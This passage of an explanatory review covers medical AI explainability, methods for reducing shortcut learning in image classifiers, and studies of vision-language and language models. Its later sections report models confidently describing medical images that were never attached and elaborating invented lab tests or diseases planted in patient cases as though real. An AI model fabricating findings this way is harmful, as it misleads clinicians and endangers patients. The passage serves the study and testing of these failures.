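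Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam shared her distrust of explanations but drew a different conclusion. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), they argued that current methods are unlikely to justify trust in a decision about a single patient. Doctors have to guess what a highlighted region means, and tend to assume that the network relied on what they would have looked for themselves. The three recommended thorough internal and external validation instead, and warned against making explanations a requirement for clinical use.

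In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London questioned whether medicine needs explanations at all. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium treats bipolar disorder is still uncertain. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so London thought verifying that a method gives accurate results could matter more than explaining how it does so. On this view, insisting on explanations could harm patients by ruling out the more accurate tool.

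#### Tabular records

Rudin's case is strongest for models like the additive model of pneumonia deaths, which was readable, outperformed logistic regression and exposed the asthma pattern. That pattern would have improved the model's score on held-out records. Ghassemi and colleagues' objection is much weaker for such a model, because its graphs show the actual calculation rather than a second method's estimate of it. However, a model with hundreds of terms may be too large to read in practice.

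The asthma case also shows why London's comparison with aspirin and lithium requires testing a model's effect on patients. Doctors accepted those drugs because of their effects on the people who took them. A validation study on stored records measures how well a model predicts deaths under existing care, and the pneumonia model would have done well on that measure. Only a study of what happens when doctors act on the score resembles a drug trial. Improved survival in such a study would be a strong reason to use an opaque model, while a good AUC on old records is a much weaker one.

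#### Images

Readable models are much harder to build for images, because a single pixel has no meaning and nobody can write a short rule over a million of them. Rudin pointed to networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with parts of training pictures, for example identifying a bird's species because its head resembles a stored example. This is more transparent than a map added afterwards, since the comparison is a real step in the calculation. But the network still determines what counts as similar, and two patches of lung might match because of the disease or because of the scanner. A design that divides its decision among patches has the same limit, because it can show exactly which patches contributed without showing what in them counted as evidence.

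Ghassemi and colleagues therefore have the better argument for most current image models, although external validation is not enough without subgroup and paired-image tests, which explanations can help to choose. London's comparison with drugs also fits image models imperfectly. An aspirin tablet is chemically the same in every hospital, but a new scanner changes the network's input and retraining changes the network itself, so a trial's results can stop applying without anyone noticing.

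### What a patient or a defendant needs reasons for

A validation study measures how a model performs across a group. It might establish that the model finds 89% of sick patients, but a particular patient also needs to know whether the model used correct information about them. A patient scored by the additive model could see that a zero for a blood test nobody had ordered had lowered their estimated risk, and could ask for the test. With only the model's average accuracy, the patient would not know what to correct, whether they resembled the people in the study, or which change in their condition would have led to a different recommendation.

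Patients can often get reasons for a diagnosis from somewhere other than the model. A radiologist can look at the scan again, and a biopsy can confirm or rule out a tumour even if no one knows how the network reached its answer. Patients can also usually refuse the treatment. Both make an opaque but well-tested diagnostic tool easier to accept.

When a model rates a defendant as likely to reoffend, no test like a biopsy can check the prediction, because the crime has not happened. If the court detains the defendant, it may never be possible to find out whether the prediction was right. The defendant can't decline the decision, and it is not made for their benefit, so London's comparison with medicines hardly applies. They can only contest the facts that went into the score, the weight each one received and the fairness of using it against them. An approximate explanation is dangerous because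 the defendant might spend a hearing disputing a factor that the model never used. With a readable model, they can dispute the actual rule. The court still has to justify that rule, because a person can follow every step of a calculation that counts past arrests and reasonably object that arrests should not count.

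## Training a model to rely less on misleading cues

Suppose a clinic wants to train a network to recognise skin cancer from 2,000 photographs. Doctors tend to place a ruler next to lesions that worry them, so most of the malignant lesions have one. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Ruler | No ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 900 | 100 |
| Benign | 100 | 900 |

A rule that calls lesions with a ruler malignant and all others benign is right for 1,800 photographs, or 90%. But it is wrong about every malignant lesion without a ruler and every benign lesion with one, so its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the subgroup where it does worst, is 0%. Suppose another rule uses the lesion itself and is right 80% of the time in all four groups, so that its average and worst-group accuracy are both 80%. The table also gives the cross-entropy loss of each rule and of the best way to combine them.

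| Rule | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Average loss | Largest group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler only | 90% | 0% | 0.33 | 2.30 |
| Lesion only | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ruler and lesion | 90% | 0% | 0.25 | 1.67 |

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it favours a rule based on the ruler over one based on the lesion's appearance, and a rule that combines the two over either alone. The combined rule shifts the log odds of cancer by 2.2 for the ruler and by 1.4 for the lesion's appearance. Because the ruler has more weight, the combined rule makes the same diagnoses as the ruler alone, even when the lesion's appearance suggests the opposite. Minimising the largest group loss instead leads to the rule based on the lesion alone.

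The methods below are meant to make a network rely less on misleading cues, such as a ruler in a photo of a skin lesion, and more on the lesion itself. They all require someone to have already found the cue, for instance through a dataset audit.

### Giving rare groups more weight

The simplest method is rebalancing. Developers show the network photographs from the two rare groups nine times as often, so that rulers become equally common among benign and malignant lesions. Classifying lesions by whether a ruler is present is then right only half the time. Developers need to know which training photographs contain a ruler to do this. Repeating 100 photographs doesn't add any new lesions, though, and a large network may memorise them. Developers also can't use repetition to rebalance a group that has no photographs.

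Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) targets the worst group directly. If group g has n_g images, training looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of [ max over g of (1/n_g) × Σ Loss( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ ) ]

where the sum covers the images in group g. In practice, the software gives each group a weight and keeps raising the weights of groups with high losses. It needs the group of every training image, but not of the images the model meets in use.

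*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) shows that group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains a model to reduce its largest group loss, can fail with large networks. A network that has memorised its training images has almost no loss in any group, so there is almost nothing left to reduce. One task was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where only 1,387 of 162,770 training images showed blond men. Accuracy in the worst group was 41% with both ordinary training and group DRO. The researchers then penalised large parameters heavily, which stopped the networks from fitting the training images perfectly. Worst-group accuracy rose to 87% with group DRO but fell to 38% with ordinary training.

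Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with rebalancing, tuning both over the same range of settings. On the hair task, rebalancing reached 83% accuracy in the worst group and group DRO reached 89%, and each lowered average accuracy by 2 points compared with ordinary training. In a language task, networks judged whether one sentence contradicted another, and words such as "never" were the misleading cue. Rebalancing did not help on this task, scoring 65% in the worst group, compared with 66% for ordinary training and 78% for group DRO.

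### Retraining only the last layer

The combined rule in the ruler example already uses the lesion but gives it too little weight, so a repair that needs less computation may be enough. The last layer of a network weighs the features that earlier layers have extracted, so developers can freeze those earlier layers and retrain only the last one on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. In the example, this would cut the ruler's weight from 2.2 to 0 and leave the lesion's at 1.4.

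Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed why retraining only a network's last layer can work. They trained a network on pictures in which every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38% on pictures with mixed backgrounds, but 94% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds but made little use of that information when the pictures showed water or land.

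Retraining the last layer fails if the earlier layers have not learned the relevant feature. In another test, each picture showed a handwritten digit above a car or a truck, and the digit perfectly predicted which vehicle it was. The researchers could not recover the vehicle with high accuracy using this method. The bird network also benefited from earlier training on a large collection of everyday photographs, which may help less with faint signs of disease. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on medical data and concluded that it could improve worst-group accuracy but left models susceptible to spurious correlations.

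### Removing the cue from the features

Other methods change the earlier layers, so that the features used for the diagnosis carry no information about the cue. In adversarial training, a second classifier tries to guess from those features whether there is a ruler, while the rest of the network learns to make it fail. The network minimises

Loss(diagnosis) − λ × Loss(cue)

where λ sets how strongly to suppress the cue. Alternatively, developers can divide the features into a part z₁ for the diagnosis and a part z₂ for the cue, and minimise

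½ × [ Loss(diagnosis from z₁) + Loss(cue from z₂) ] + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. One choice is distance correlation, which is high if images that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂. Another is mutual information, which requires an additional network to estimate. The concept penalty in Reveal2Revise, described earlier, has a similar aim. These methods usually need the cue recorded for every training image. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) points out that separating features this way also assumes the cue is irrelevant to the task, which may not be true.

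### Learning from a specialist teacher

Boland and colleagues propose distillation, in which one network learns partly by imitating another. They train a "specialist teacher" on a small set of images chosen to be free of the cue. A student network then trains on the large, flawed dataset, with a penalty for predictions that differ from the teacher's. The penalty applies at several layers as well as to the final prediction, because a network may pick up a simple cue in its early layers.

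The method doesn't require labeling the cue throughout the large dataset, but it does require keeping the cue out of the teacher's images, which can be difficult. The student's performance declined noticeably when a faint noise pattern, or a small square in a fixed position, appeared in just 5% of the teacher's positive images and none of its negative ones. A square whose position varied did little harm even at 15%.

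### A benchmark on chest X-rays and eye scans

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared ten training methods on three tasks, each with a known cue:

- handwritten digits, where the cue was the thickness of the writing;
- fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, where the cue was the patient's sex;
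- drusen, which are deposits under the retina, on eye scans, where the cue was artificial image noise.

In each training set, the cue matched the label in 95% of images. The researchers tested the networks on the original test set, on a balanced set in which cue and label were unrelated, and on an inverted set in which the cue matched the label in only 5% of images. A network that relies on the cue should do badly on the inverted set.

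The table shows the AUC on the inverted sets, with the standard deviation over five training runs. The next column shows how often a simple classifier correctly guessed the patient's sex from the features meant for the diagnosis; chance is 50%.

| Method | Lung fluid, AUC | Drusen, AUC | Sex guessed from diagnostic features | Training time, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 ± 0.04 | 0.74 ± 0.15 | 85% | 6 min |
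| Rebalancing | 0.84 ± 0.05 | 0.90 ± 0.09 | 67% | 2 min |
| Adversarial | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 69% | 19 min |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 0.72 ± 0.09 | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 61% | 8 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 ± 0.09 | 0.88 ± 0.05 | 76% | 14 min |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.85 ± 0.04 | 0.98 ± 0.00 | 54% | 3 min |
| Mutual information | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 52% | 52 min |
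| Mutual information + rebalancing | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 50% | 23 min |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.49 ± 0.04 | 0.82 ± 0.03 | 82% | 5 min |
| Maximum mean discrepancy + rebalancing | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 60% | 1 min |

All ten methods used the same network design, training images and tests for each task, so their results can be compared directly, although the researchers chose some settings separately for each method. They conclude that the best methods combine rebalancing with a penalty on dependence, and they recommend distance correlation because models train much faster with it than with mutual information.

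The best methods' advantage over rebalancing alone comes mostly from the eye scans, where the cue was artificial. On the X-rays, rebalancing scored 0.84 and the best methods 0.85, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. On the digits, the scores were 0.97 and 0.98. A team that knows which cue is misleading its model should therefore try rebalancing first, and use a more complicated method only if it performs better.

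Rebalancing did leave more information about the cue in the diagnostic features. A classifier could correctly guess the patient's sex from them 67% of the time and detect the artificial noise in eye scans 80% of the time. The network evidently retained the cue without relying on it much, as the photoacoustic networks did when the device did not correlate with the disease. Removing the information completely might still be worthwhile if later retraining could restore the shortcut, which the benchmark did not test.

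Maximum mean discrepancy did worst at separating the features, and adding rebalancing made it worse on the eye scans, where the noise became detectable 96% of the time. Müller and Berens suggest that the measure is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A more basic problem may be that the formula they give compares the overall distribution of z₁ with that of z₂, so it would be about zero if the two were identical copies, even though identical copies are completely dependent.

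The benefit of correction also depended on how strong the correlation was. For the digits, no method helped much until the cue matched the label in more than 85% of training images, and for the eye scans the gains began at about 90%. For the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. A team with a weak correlation may gain little, and should measure the effect on its own data. The benchmark did not include group DRO, last-layer retraining or distillation, and it compressed each image into four numbers, far fewer than most medical networks use.

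### Which other results are like for like

In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) extended the mutual-information method to several cues at once. They tested it on predicting age group from brain MRI, with the patient's sex and the scan's source as cues, and twice on detecting lung fluid from X-rays. The table gives accuracy on inverted test sets.

| Task | Cues | Ordinary training | Rebalancing | MIMM-X |
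|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, brain MRI | Sex, source | 27.2% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| Lung fluid, X-ray | Sex, age | 42.6% | 70.3% | 70.4% |
| Lung fluid, X-ray | Sex, age, other lung diseases | 57.4% | 69.4% | 70.2% |

The gains over rebalancing are less than one percentage point, and the results don't include error bars. Rebalancing did better on brain scans with no correlation between cue and label (87.3% against 82.6%). Fay and colleagues argue that rebalancing takes more computation to train with because it repeats images, which increased the brain dataset by 224%. In Müller and Berens's benchmark, however, rebalancing was much faster than estimating mutual information.

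Boland and colleagues report much larger gains for distillation. They planted cues in X-rays of collapsed lungs and measured the gap in sensitivity between ill patients whose images had the cue and those whose images did not. When the cue was a square in a fixed position that matched the label 95% of the time, the gap was 91 percentage points for ordinary training, 98 for group DRO and 9 for distillation. When the cue was noise, the gaps were 94, 99 and 37 points, respectively.

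This comparison gives distillation an advantage. Its teacher learned from clean images, 20% of the original training set, and the researchers do not describe giving any to the competing methods. Last-layer retraining could also have used clean images, but the researchers did not include it in the comparison. They also ran group DRO with its recommended settings instead of tuning it to their data, although Sagawa and colleagues had shown that its performance depends heavily on its settings. Still, the results show that a few clean images can help a great deal. On skin images, a teacher trained on only 56 images substantially reduced the student's reliance on the planted cue.

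*SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) deals with real rulers as the misleading cue. An expert labels 20 images with a ruler and 20 without, and software uses them to estimate which other images contain one. A fixed, pretrained network then turns each image into a list of numbers, and a small network on top of it is trained to give similar numbers to images with the same diagnosis, especially if they show the same patient and differ only in the ruler. The researchers tested the method on ISIC 2020, a collection of skin images, and on X-rays of collapsed lungs, where the cue was any medical device.

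| Method | Image encoder | Worst group, X-rays | Worst group, skin | AUC, skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | BiomedCLIP | 36% | 0% | 0.863 |
| Logistic regression, rare groups weighted | BiomedCLIP | 71% | 59% | 0.835 |
| Last-layer retraining | ResNet-50 | 59% | 27% | 0.858 |
| SpurCon | BiomedCLIP | 73% | 65% | 0.848 |

BiomedCLIP learned from medical images and text, whereas the ResNet-50 was first trained on everyday photographs. Only the two versions of logistic regression used the same encoder as SpurCon, so SpurCon's lead over last-layer retraining may come partly from the encoder. SpurCon beat weighted logistic regression, a simple form of rebalancing, by 2 points on X-rays and 6 on skin images. The smallest group in the skin test, malignant lesions with a ruler, has 27 images. If that was the worst group, each image counts for 3.7 points, and the 6-point gain amounts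 to fewer than two images.

The 0% for plain logistic regression is also easy to misread, because it probably reflects the rarity of cancer more than reliance on rulers. Only 115 of the 6,345 skin test images are malignant, so a model that called everything benign would be right 98.2% of the time, the same average accuracy that Nadir and colleagues report for logistic regression. Its AUC was slightly higher than SpurCon's, so it ranked lesions at least as well. SpurCon's average accuracy was 80%, which means roughly 1,250 errors, mostly harmless lesions that it called malignant. Some clinics might accept those errors to find more cancers, but lowering the logistic regression model's threshold would also flag more cancers.

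### Cues that survive correction

Müller and Berens warn that a model can switch to another shortcut when training suppresses the one it was using. In the COVID-19 X-rays discussed earlier, a network that could no longer use the left-right markers could still have relied on the image borders or the position of the shoulders instead of signs of the disease.

Some cues are also spread so widely through an image that nobody can cut them out. In 2022, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues reported in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which doctors can't do by looking at the images. The networks achieved AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, including on images from other institutions. Body-mass index and disease did not explain the result, since they predicted race with AUCs of only 0.55 and 0.61. The networks could recognise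 race from many parts of the body, and from images filtered so heavily that people could no longer tell they were X-rays.

In 2024, Yang, Zhang and colleagues found in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that networks for diagnosing disease use demographic information as a shortcut. They studied X-rays from six collections around the world, along with skin and eye images. On data like the training data, correcting the shortcuts reduced the differences in error rates between patient groups. But the models that best balanced accuracy and fairness on that data often did not do so at new sites. A hospital that buys a corrected model therefore can't rely on the seller's figures and has to compare error rates between groups of its own patients.

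Yang and colleagues also found that models whose features carried less information about patients' demographics were often the fairest at new sites. This somewhat supports removing such information, but it doesn't show that removing more will always help.

### When removing a cue removes medical information

Sometimes a disease really is more common in one group. Suppose it affects 300 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women. A perfect model would flag 30% of the men and 10% of the women, so its output would carry some information about sex. If developers force the output to be independent of sex while still flagging 400 people, the model has to flag 200 men and 200 women. It will miss at least 100 sick men and falsely flag at least 100 healthy women.

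The same conflict may explain why distance correlation did poorly on its own in the X-ray benchmark. Sex and lung fluid matched in 95% of training images, so features that predicted the diagnosis well could not also be independent of sex. Rebalancing removed this conflict by removing the link between the two labels. The conflict can't be the whole explanation, though, because mutual information worked well without rebalancing. Developers can also avoid the conflict by penalising only the information about sex that remains once the diagnosis is known, much as the dataset audits measured detectability.

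That adjustment doesn't determine which features a model should stop using. One cue that Fay and colleagues separated from lung fluid was the presence of other diseases on the same X-ray. Heart failure often enlarges the heart and causes fluid to collect around the lungs, so an enlarged heart gives a radiologist good reason to look more closely for fluid. A network that ignores the heart may be less likely to report fluid just because the heart is large, but it may also miss a small amount of fluid that the radiologist would have found.

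## Checking whether medical language models use the evidence they are given

The classifiers discussed so far turn an image into a score. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so a doctor can attach an X-ray and ask whether it shows a fracture. Such a model can learn the same shortcuts from its images, and it can also use cues in the wording of the question. For example, asking where a fracture is implies that there is one.

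Testers can check what a model's answer depends on by withholding or changing the image, adding a false statement to the text, or altering details that should not affect the answer.

### Asking about an image that is not there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about images without attaching the images. The questions covered 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates, and the models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 judged the replies, counting each one as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time.

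The models described the missing images in specific detail. Gemini 3 Pro reported a stroke on a brain scan that did not exist and named the artery involved. For the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 reported kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle.

Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction, made the problem worse. Most then produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' chat apps detected a missing image more often than the same models accessed through the programming interfaces that other software uses. But adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" raised the apps' mirage rates to similar levels. Hospital software could easily add such a line automatically, even when the upload has failed.

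The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five types of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. It named a disease more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis, and its diagnoses included heart attack and melanoma. The prompt said that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which may have encouraged such answers. The study had not been peer reviewed when it appeared in March 2026, according to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate*.

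### Benchmark scores without images

Companies often support claims about a model's medical ability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six image and video benchmarks, with and without the images, and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

MicroVQA, for example, has 1,042 questions about microscope images, each with up to five options. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of the questions (456) correctly without the images and 61.5% with the images, so its mirage score was 43.8 / 61.5 = 71%. The models' average mirage scores across the six benchmarks were between 70% and 80%.

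The mirage score exaggerates how much a model can work out from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. Random guessing among five options would score 20%, which is 0.33 of GPT-5.1's 61.5% accuracy with images. Counting only accuracy above chance, GPT-5.1 kept (43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20), or 57%, of its performance when the images were removed. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scored 75% with images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 0.67. Some of the above-chance accuracy without images is legitimate, since a question that describes the patient's history may contain most of the evidence.

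*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows average accuracy on the medical benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray questions | 31% | 67% |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 28% | 46% |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | 61% | 74% |
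| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 57% | 60% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical exam questions) | 41% | 43% |

On questions about scanned documents, by contrast, accuracy rose from 12% without the images to 89% with them. The models can evidently read images, but some medical benchmarks barely measure whether they do. GPT-5.5's results are less reliable than the others' because 79% of its replies without images were empty, and the comparison excludes those questions.

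Asadi and colleagues also took a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a small language model that can't process images, and trained it on 100,000 ReXVQA questions and answers with the X-rays removed. On the benchmark's held-out questions, it outperformed every leading vision-language model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that the questions contain patterns that predict the answers, and that held-out questions from the same source contain the same patterns. The comparison reveals little about radiologists' skill, because they had not studied 100,000 of the benchmark's own questions. The model also wrote plausible explanations of X-rays it had never received, so a written explanation is no better than a saliency map as proof that a model used the right evidence.

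GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they removed the image without saying so. Developers who use the first method to look for questions that a model can answer from the text alone may therefore find too few. A better test is to remove the image and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, as a failed upload would.

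### Does removing the easy questions fix the benchmark?

Asadi and colleagues propose a cleaning method called B-Clean. The tester:

1. runs every model to be compared without images;
2. removes each question that at least one of them answered correctly;
3. runs the models with images on the questions that remain.

They used it to compare GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. On MicroVQA, 240 of the 1,042 questions remained, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The method itself causes part of this fall, so the fall alone doesn't prove that the model's ability to read microscope images was mostly an illusion.

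The method can't distinguish a question that gives away its answer from one that a model got right by luck. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one of them is right 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of the time, so the method would remove nearly half of the questions even if the text contained no clues.

| Benchmark | Options | Questions removed | Expected from guessing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
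| MicroVQA | 5 | 77.0% | 48.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 5 | 74.3% | 48.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 4 | 75.3% | 57.8% |

The models did find clues in the text, since the method removed more questions than guessing would explain. With more models, however, lucky guesses account for more of the flagged questions. When Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to their five models, it flagged 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 69.9% expected from random guessing. GPT-5.5's empty replies lowered the count. The rule is more informative for open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely. It flagged 17.5% of those.

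B-Clean also discards questions on which the image helped. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with images, and B-Clean removed about 604 of these, leaving 37. GPT-5.1 answered only 456 questions correctly without images, so at least 148 of the removed questions were ones it got right with the image and wrong without it. B-Clean dropped them because a Gemini model had answered them correctly without the image. Questions that GPT-5.1 answered correctly only with the image are good evidence that it used the image, and at least 80% of them are missing from the cleaned benchmark.

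The final score of 15.4% is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. With 240 questions, the gap could be due to chance. It could also arise because GPT-5.1 had answered every remaining question wrongly without the image and sometimes repeated those wrong answers when given the image. A model that ignored images and always repeated its answers would score 0%. The remaining questions are probably also harder than average. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures and recommend using them only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

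Other methods remove fewer questions that models answered correctly by luck. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) drops a question only if the average score of several models without the image is at least two thirds. With three models guessing among five options, that would remove about 10% of questions instead of 49%. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) counts a correct answer as luck if the model gives no option a probability of at least 65%.

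A cleaned benchmark can also become outdated. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) studied legal multiple-choice questions that developers had filtered until one model could no longer pick the answer from the options alone. GPT-5.6 could still pick the answer this way for about half of the questions. The paper also recommends subtracting the part of a model's score that comes from habits such as favoring one option letter. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without seeing the questions, but only because it chose option A 92% of the time and A was correct for 29% of the questions.

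### Swapping or damaging the image

Swapping the image is a stricter test than removing it, because the correct answer can change with the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested eight systems whose parameters anyone can download on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One system answered "yes" whatever the image showed. Four others used the image, but when the researchers substituted an X-ray with the opposite correct answer, these systems repeated about half of their previously correct answers, which were now wrong.

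Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, replaced images with similar-looking ones that had a different recorded answer. This lowered the accuracy of small open models by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. The medical result may overstate how much the models ignore images, because the substitute image's recorded answer may belong to a different question, in which case the original answer could still be correct.

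Erasing only the diseased area is closer to the paired-image tests described earlier. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), nine leading models still reported between 36.8% and 66.2% of the erased lesions. The paper's own model, MedScope-4B, reported 7.4%. Its developers trained it with this problem in mind, so other researchers would need to confirm the advantage.

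Poor image quality removes evidence more gradually. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) added increasing amounts of noise or blur to images about which a model had answered correctly and confidently. Only MedGemma, a medical model from Google, had enough correct answers to analyse. They identified the level of damage at which MedGemma was confidently correct no more often than if it had always given the same answer. At that level, it still gave an answer instead of choosing "I don't know" in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of damage. Some of those answers were correct and may have used what was left of the image.

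Hospitals also need to know whether a model detects errors in its input. *MedObvious* (2026) tested 17 models on problems such as scans of the wrong body part or in the wrong orientation. The best average accuracy was 63.2%, and false alarms about normal images were common.

### Why training allows mirages

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the training objective. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. Under cross-entropy loss, the best possible model that ignores images differs from the best possible model overall by

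Loss(text only) − Loss(text and image) = I(A; V|Q)

The right-hand side is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the question alone nearly determines the answer, this is close to zero, and training does little to favour a model that uses the image. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so models don't learn from them to decline to answer in those cases.

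Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (*Mirage Probes*, 2026) suggest that two different faults produce the same behaviour. A model may answer directly from patterns in the text, or it may form an internal representation of an image that does not exist. If so, removing clues from the questions would fix only the first fault. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of two open models to predict which replies were mirages. On radiology questions, probes that examined one reply at a time were right about 72% to 75% of the time. Probes that compared a mirage with a matched reply that was not one were right 96% to 97% of the time, but a hospital would not have such pairs.

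These results depend on how the researchers defined a mirage. They applied the label if a model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. Hao and Floresca object that a model's prior guess can happen to be right, so matching answers do not prove that it ignored the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two faults as a hypothesis and leave testing their causes to future work.

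### Teaching a model to decline

Developers can add examples of when to decline to training data that lack them. Ahmed and colleagues paired each training question with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same general kind and an image from an unrelated field. The correct response to the last three was to decline. They also trained the part of the model that connects images to text, so that it would match questions with their images. The table shows the average results for four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model.

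| Image shown | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Answered as if the image were valid | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| From an unrelated field | Answered as if the image were valid | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind | Answered as if the image were valid | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Did not answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The model learned to recognise blank images almost perfectly, but it still often answered questions when given the wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. It also failed to answer about one in seven questions with a valid image, up from about one in 40. This rate ranged from 3.5% to 25% across the four runs, so a developer has to check each trained version.

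In a separate experiment, training the model only on correct images raised the rate of mirages across the three kinds of invalid image from 44.7% to 96.4%. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images still left the rate at 77.3%. A hospital that adapts a model to its own scans and reports could have the same problem unless its training data includes examples with missing or mismatched images.

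Zafar and colleagues instead rewarded a model for answering correctly and for changing its answer when they swapped the image. Accuracy on four medical benchmarks rose from 56.5% to 63.3%. But when they shuffled the pieces of an image, the new model kept its answer 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the original, so by that measure it depended on the image less.

A separate program can also check the image before the model answers. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) used one that measures how well parts of the image match the question. The researchers first tested 14 models without it, and the models answered between 76% and 100% of questions when the image was blank or unrelated. Those rates are probably too high, because they came from an automated judge that was given only the reply. Ahmed and colleagues compared a similar judge with human reviewers and found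 that about half of the replies it flagged were not mirages. The model with the lowest rate is labelled Claude Opus 4.8 in one table and Claude Opus 4 in another, so it is unclear which version Miah, Haque and colleagues tested.

The program let through only 10% of the blank and unrelated images, but on ReXVQA it could not distinguish the right chest X-ray from another one (AUC 0.497). Ordinary software is better suited to that job because it can confirm that the upload succeeded and that the patient's identification number on the image matches the one on the request, without interpreting the image.

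### Adding a false statement to the text

A model may also rely on false text even when it has the right image. *ModaLens* (2026) gave MedGemma-27B chest X-rays with and without the radiologist's written report, then swapped the X-ray for one from another study, usually of the same patient. The answer changed in 20.9% of trials without the report but only 4.3% with it. Relying on an accurate report is reasonable, and two X-rays of the same patient often show the same thing. But if the report is wrong or belongs to someone else, a model that relies on it this heavily is unlikely to detect the error.

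One way to test this is to plant a false statement and see whether the model accepts it. In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or disease that does not exist. They gave the cases to six language models, including GPT-4o, which elaborated on the invented detail as though it were real in 66% of cases on average. A warning to use only clinically validated information and to admit uncertainty lowered the average to 44%. GPT-4o did best, and the warning lowered its rate from 53% to 23%. Setting the models to give their most probable answer each time made no significant difference.

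The warning helped, but GPT-4o still accepted almost a quarter of the invented details. These rates also don't show whether the warning makes a model doubt rare but real tests and diseases. A team can check this by including some of them in the test cases, just as Ahmed and colleagues counted the valid images that the model declined to answer about.

*Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* (Omar et al., 2026) tested 20 models on false claims in more realistic settings. Overall, the models accepted the false claims about 32% of the time. They accepted nearly half of the claims that appeared in hospital discharge notes and about 9% of those that came from social media. One altered discharge note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The models apparently treated the style of a document as evidence that its contents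 were true. Style is a useful cue in most hospital records, but it fails when a doctor makes a mistake or copies an old error into a new note.

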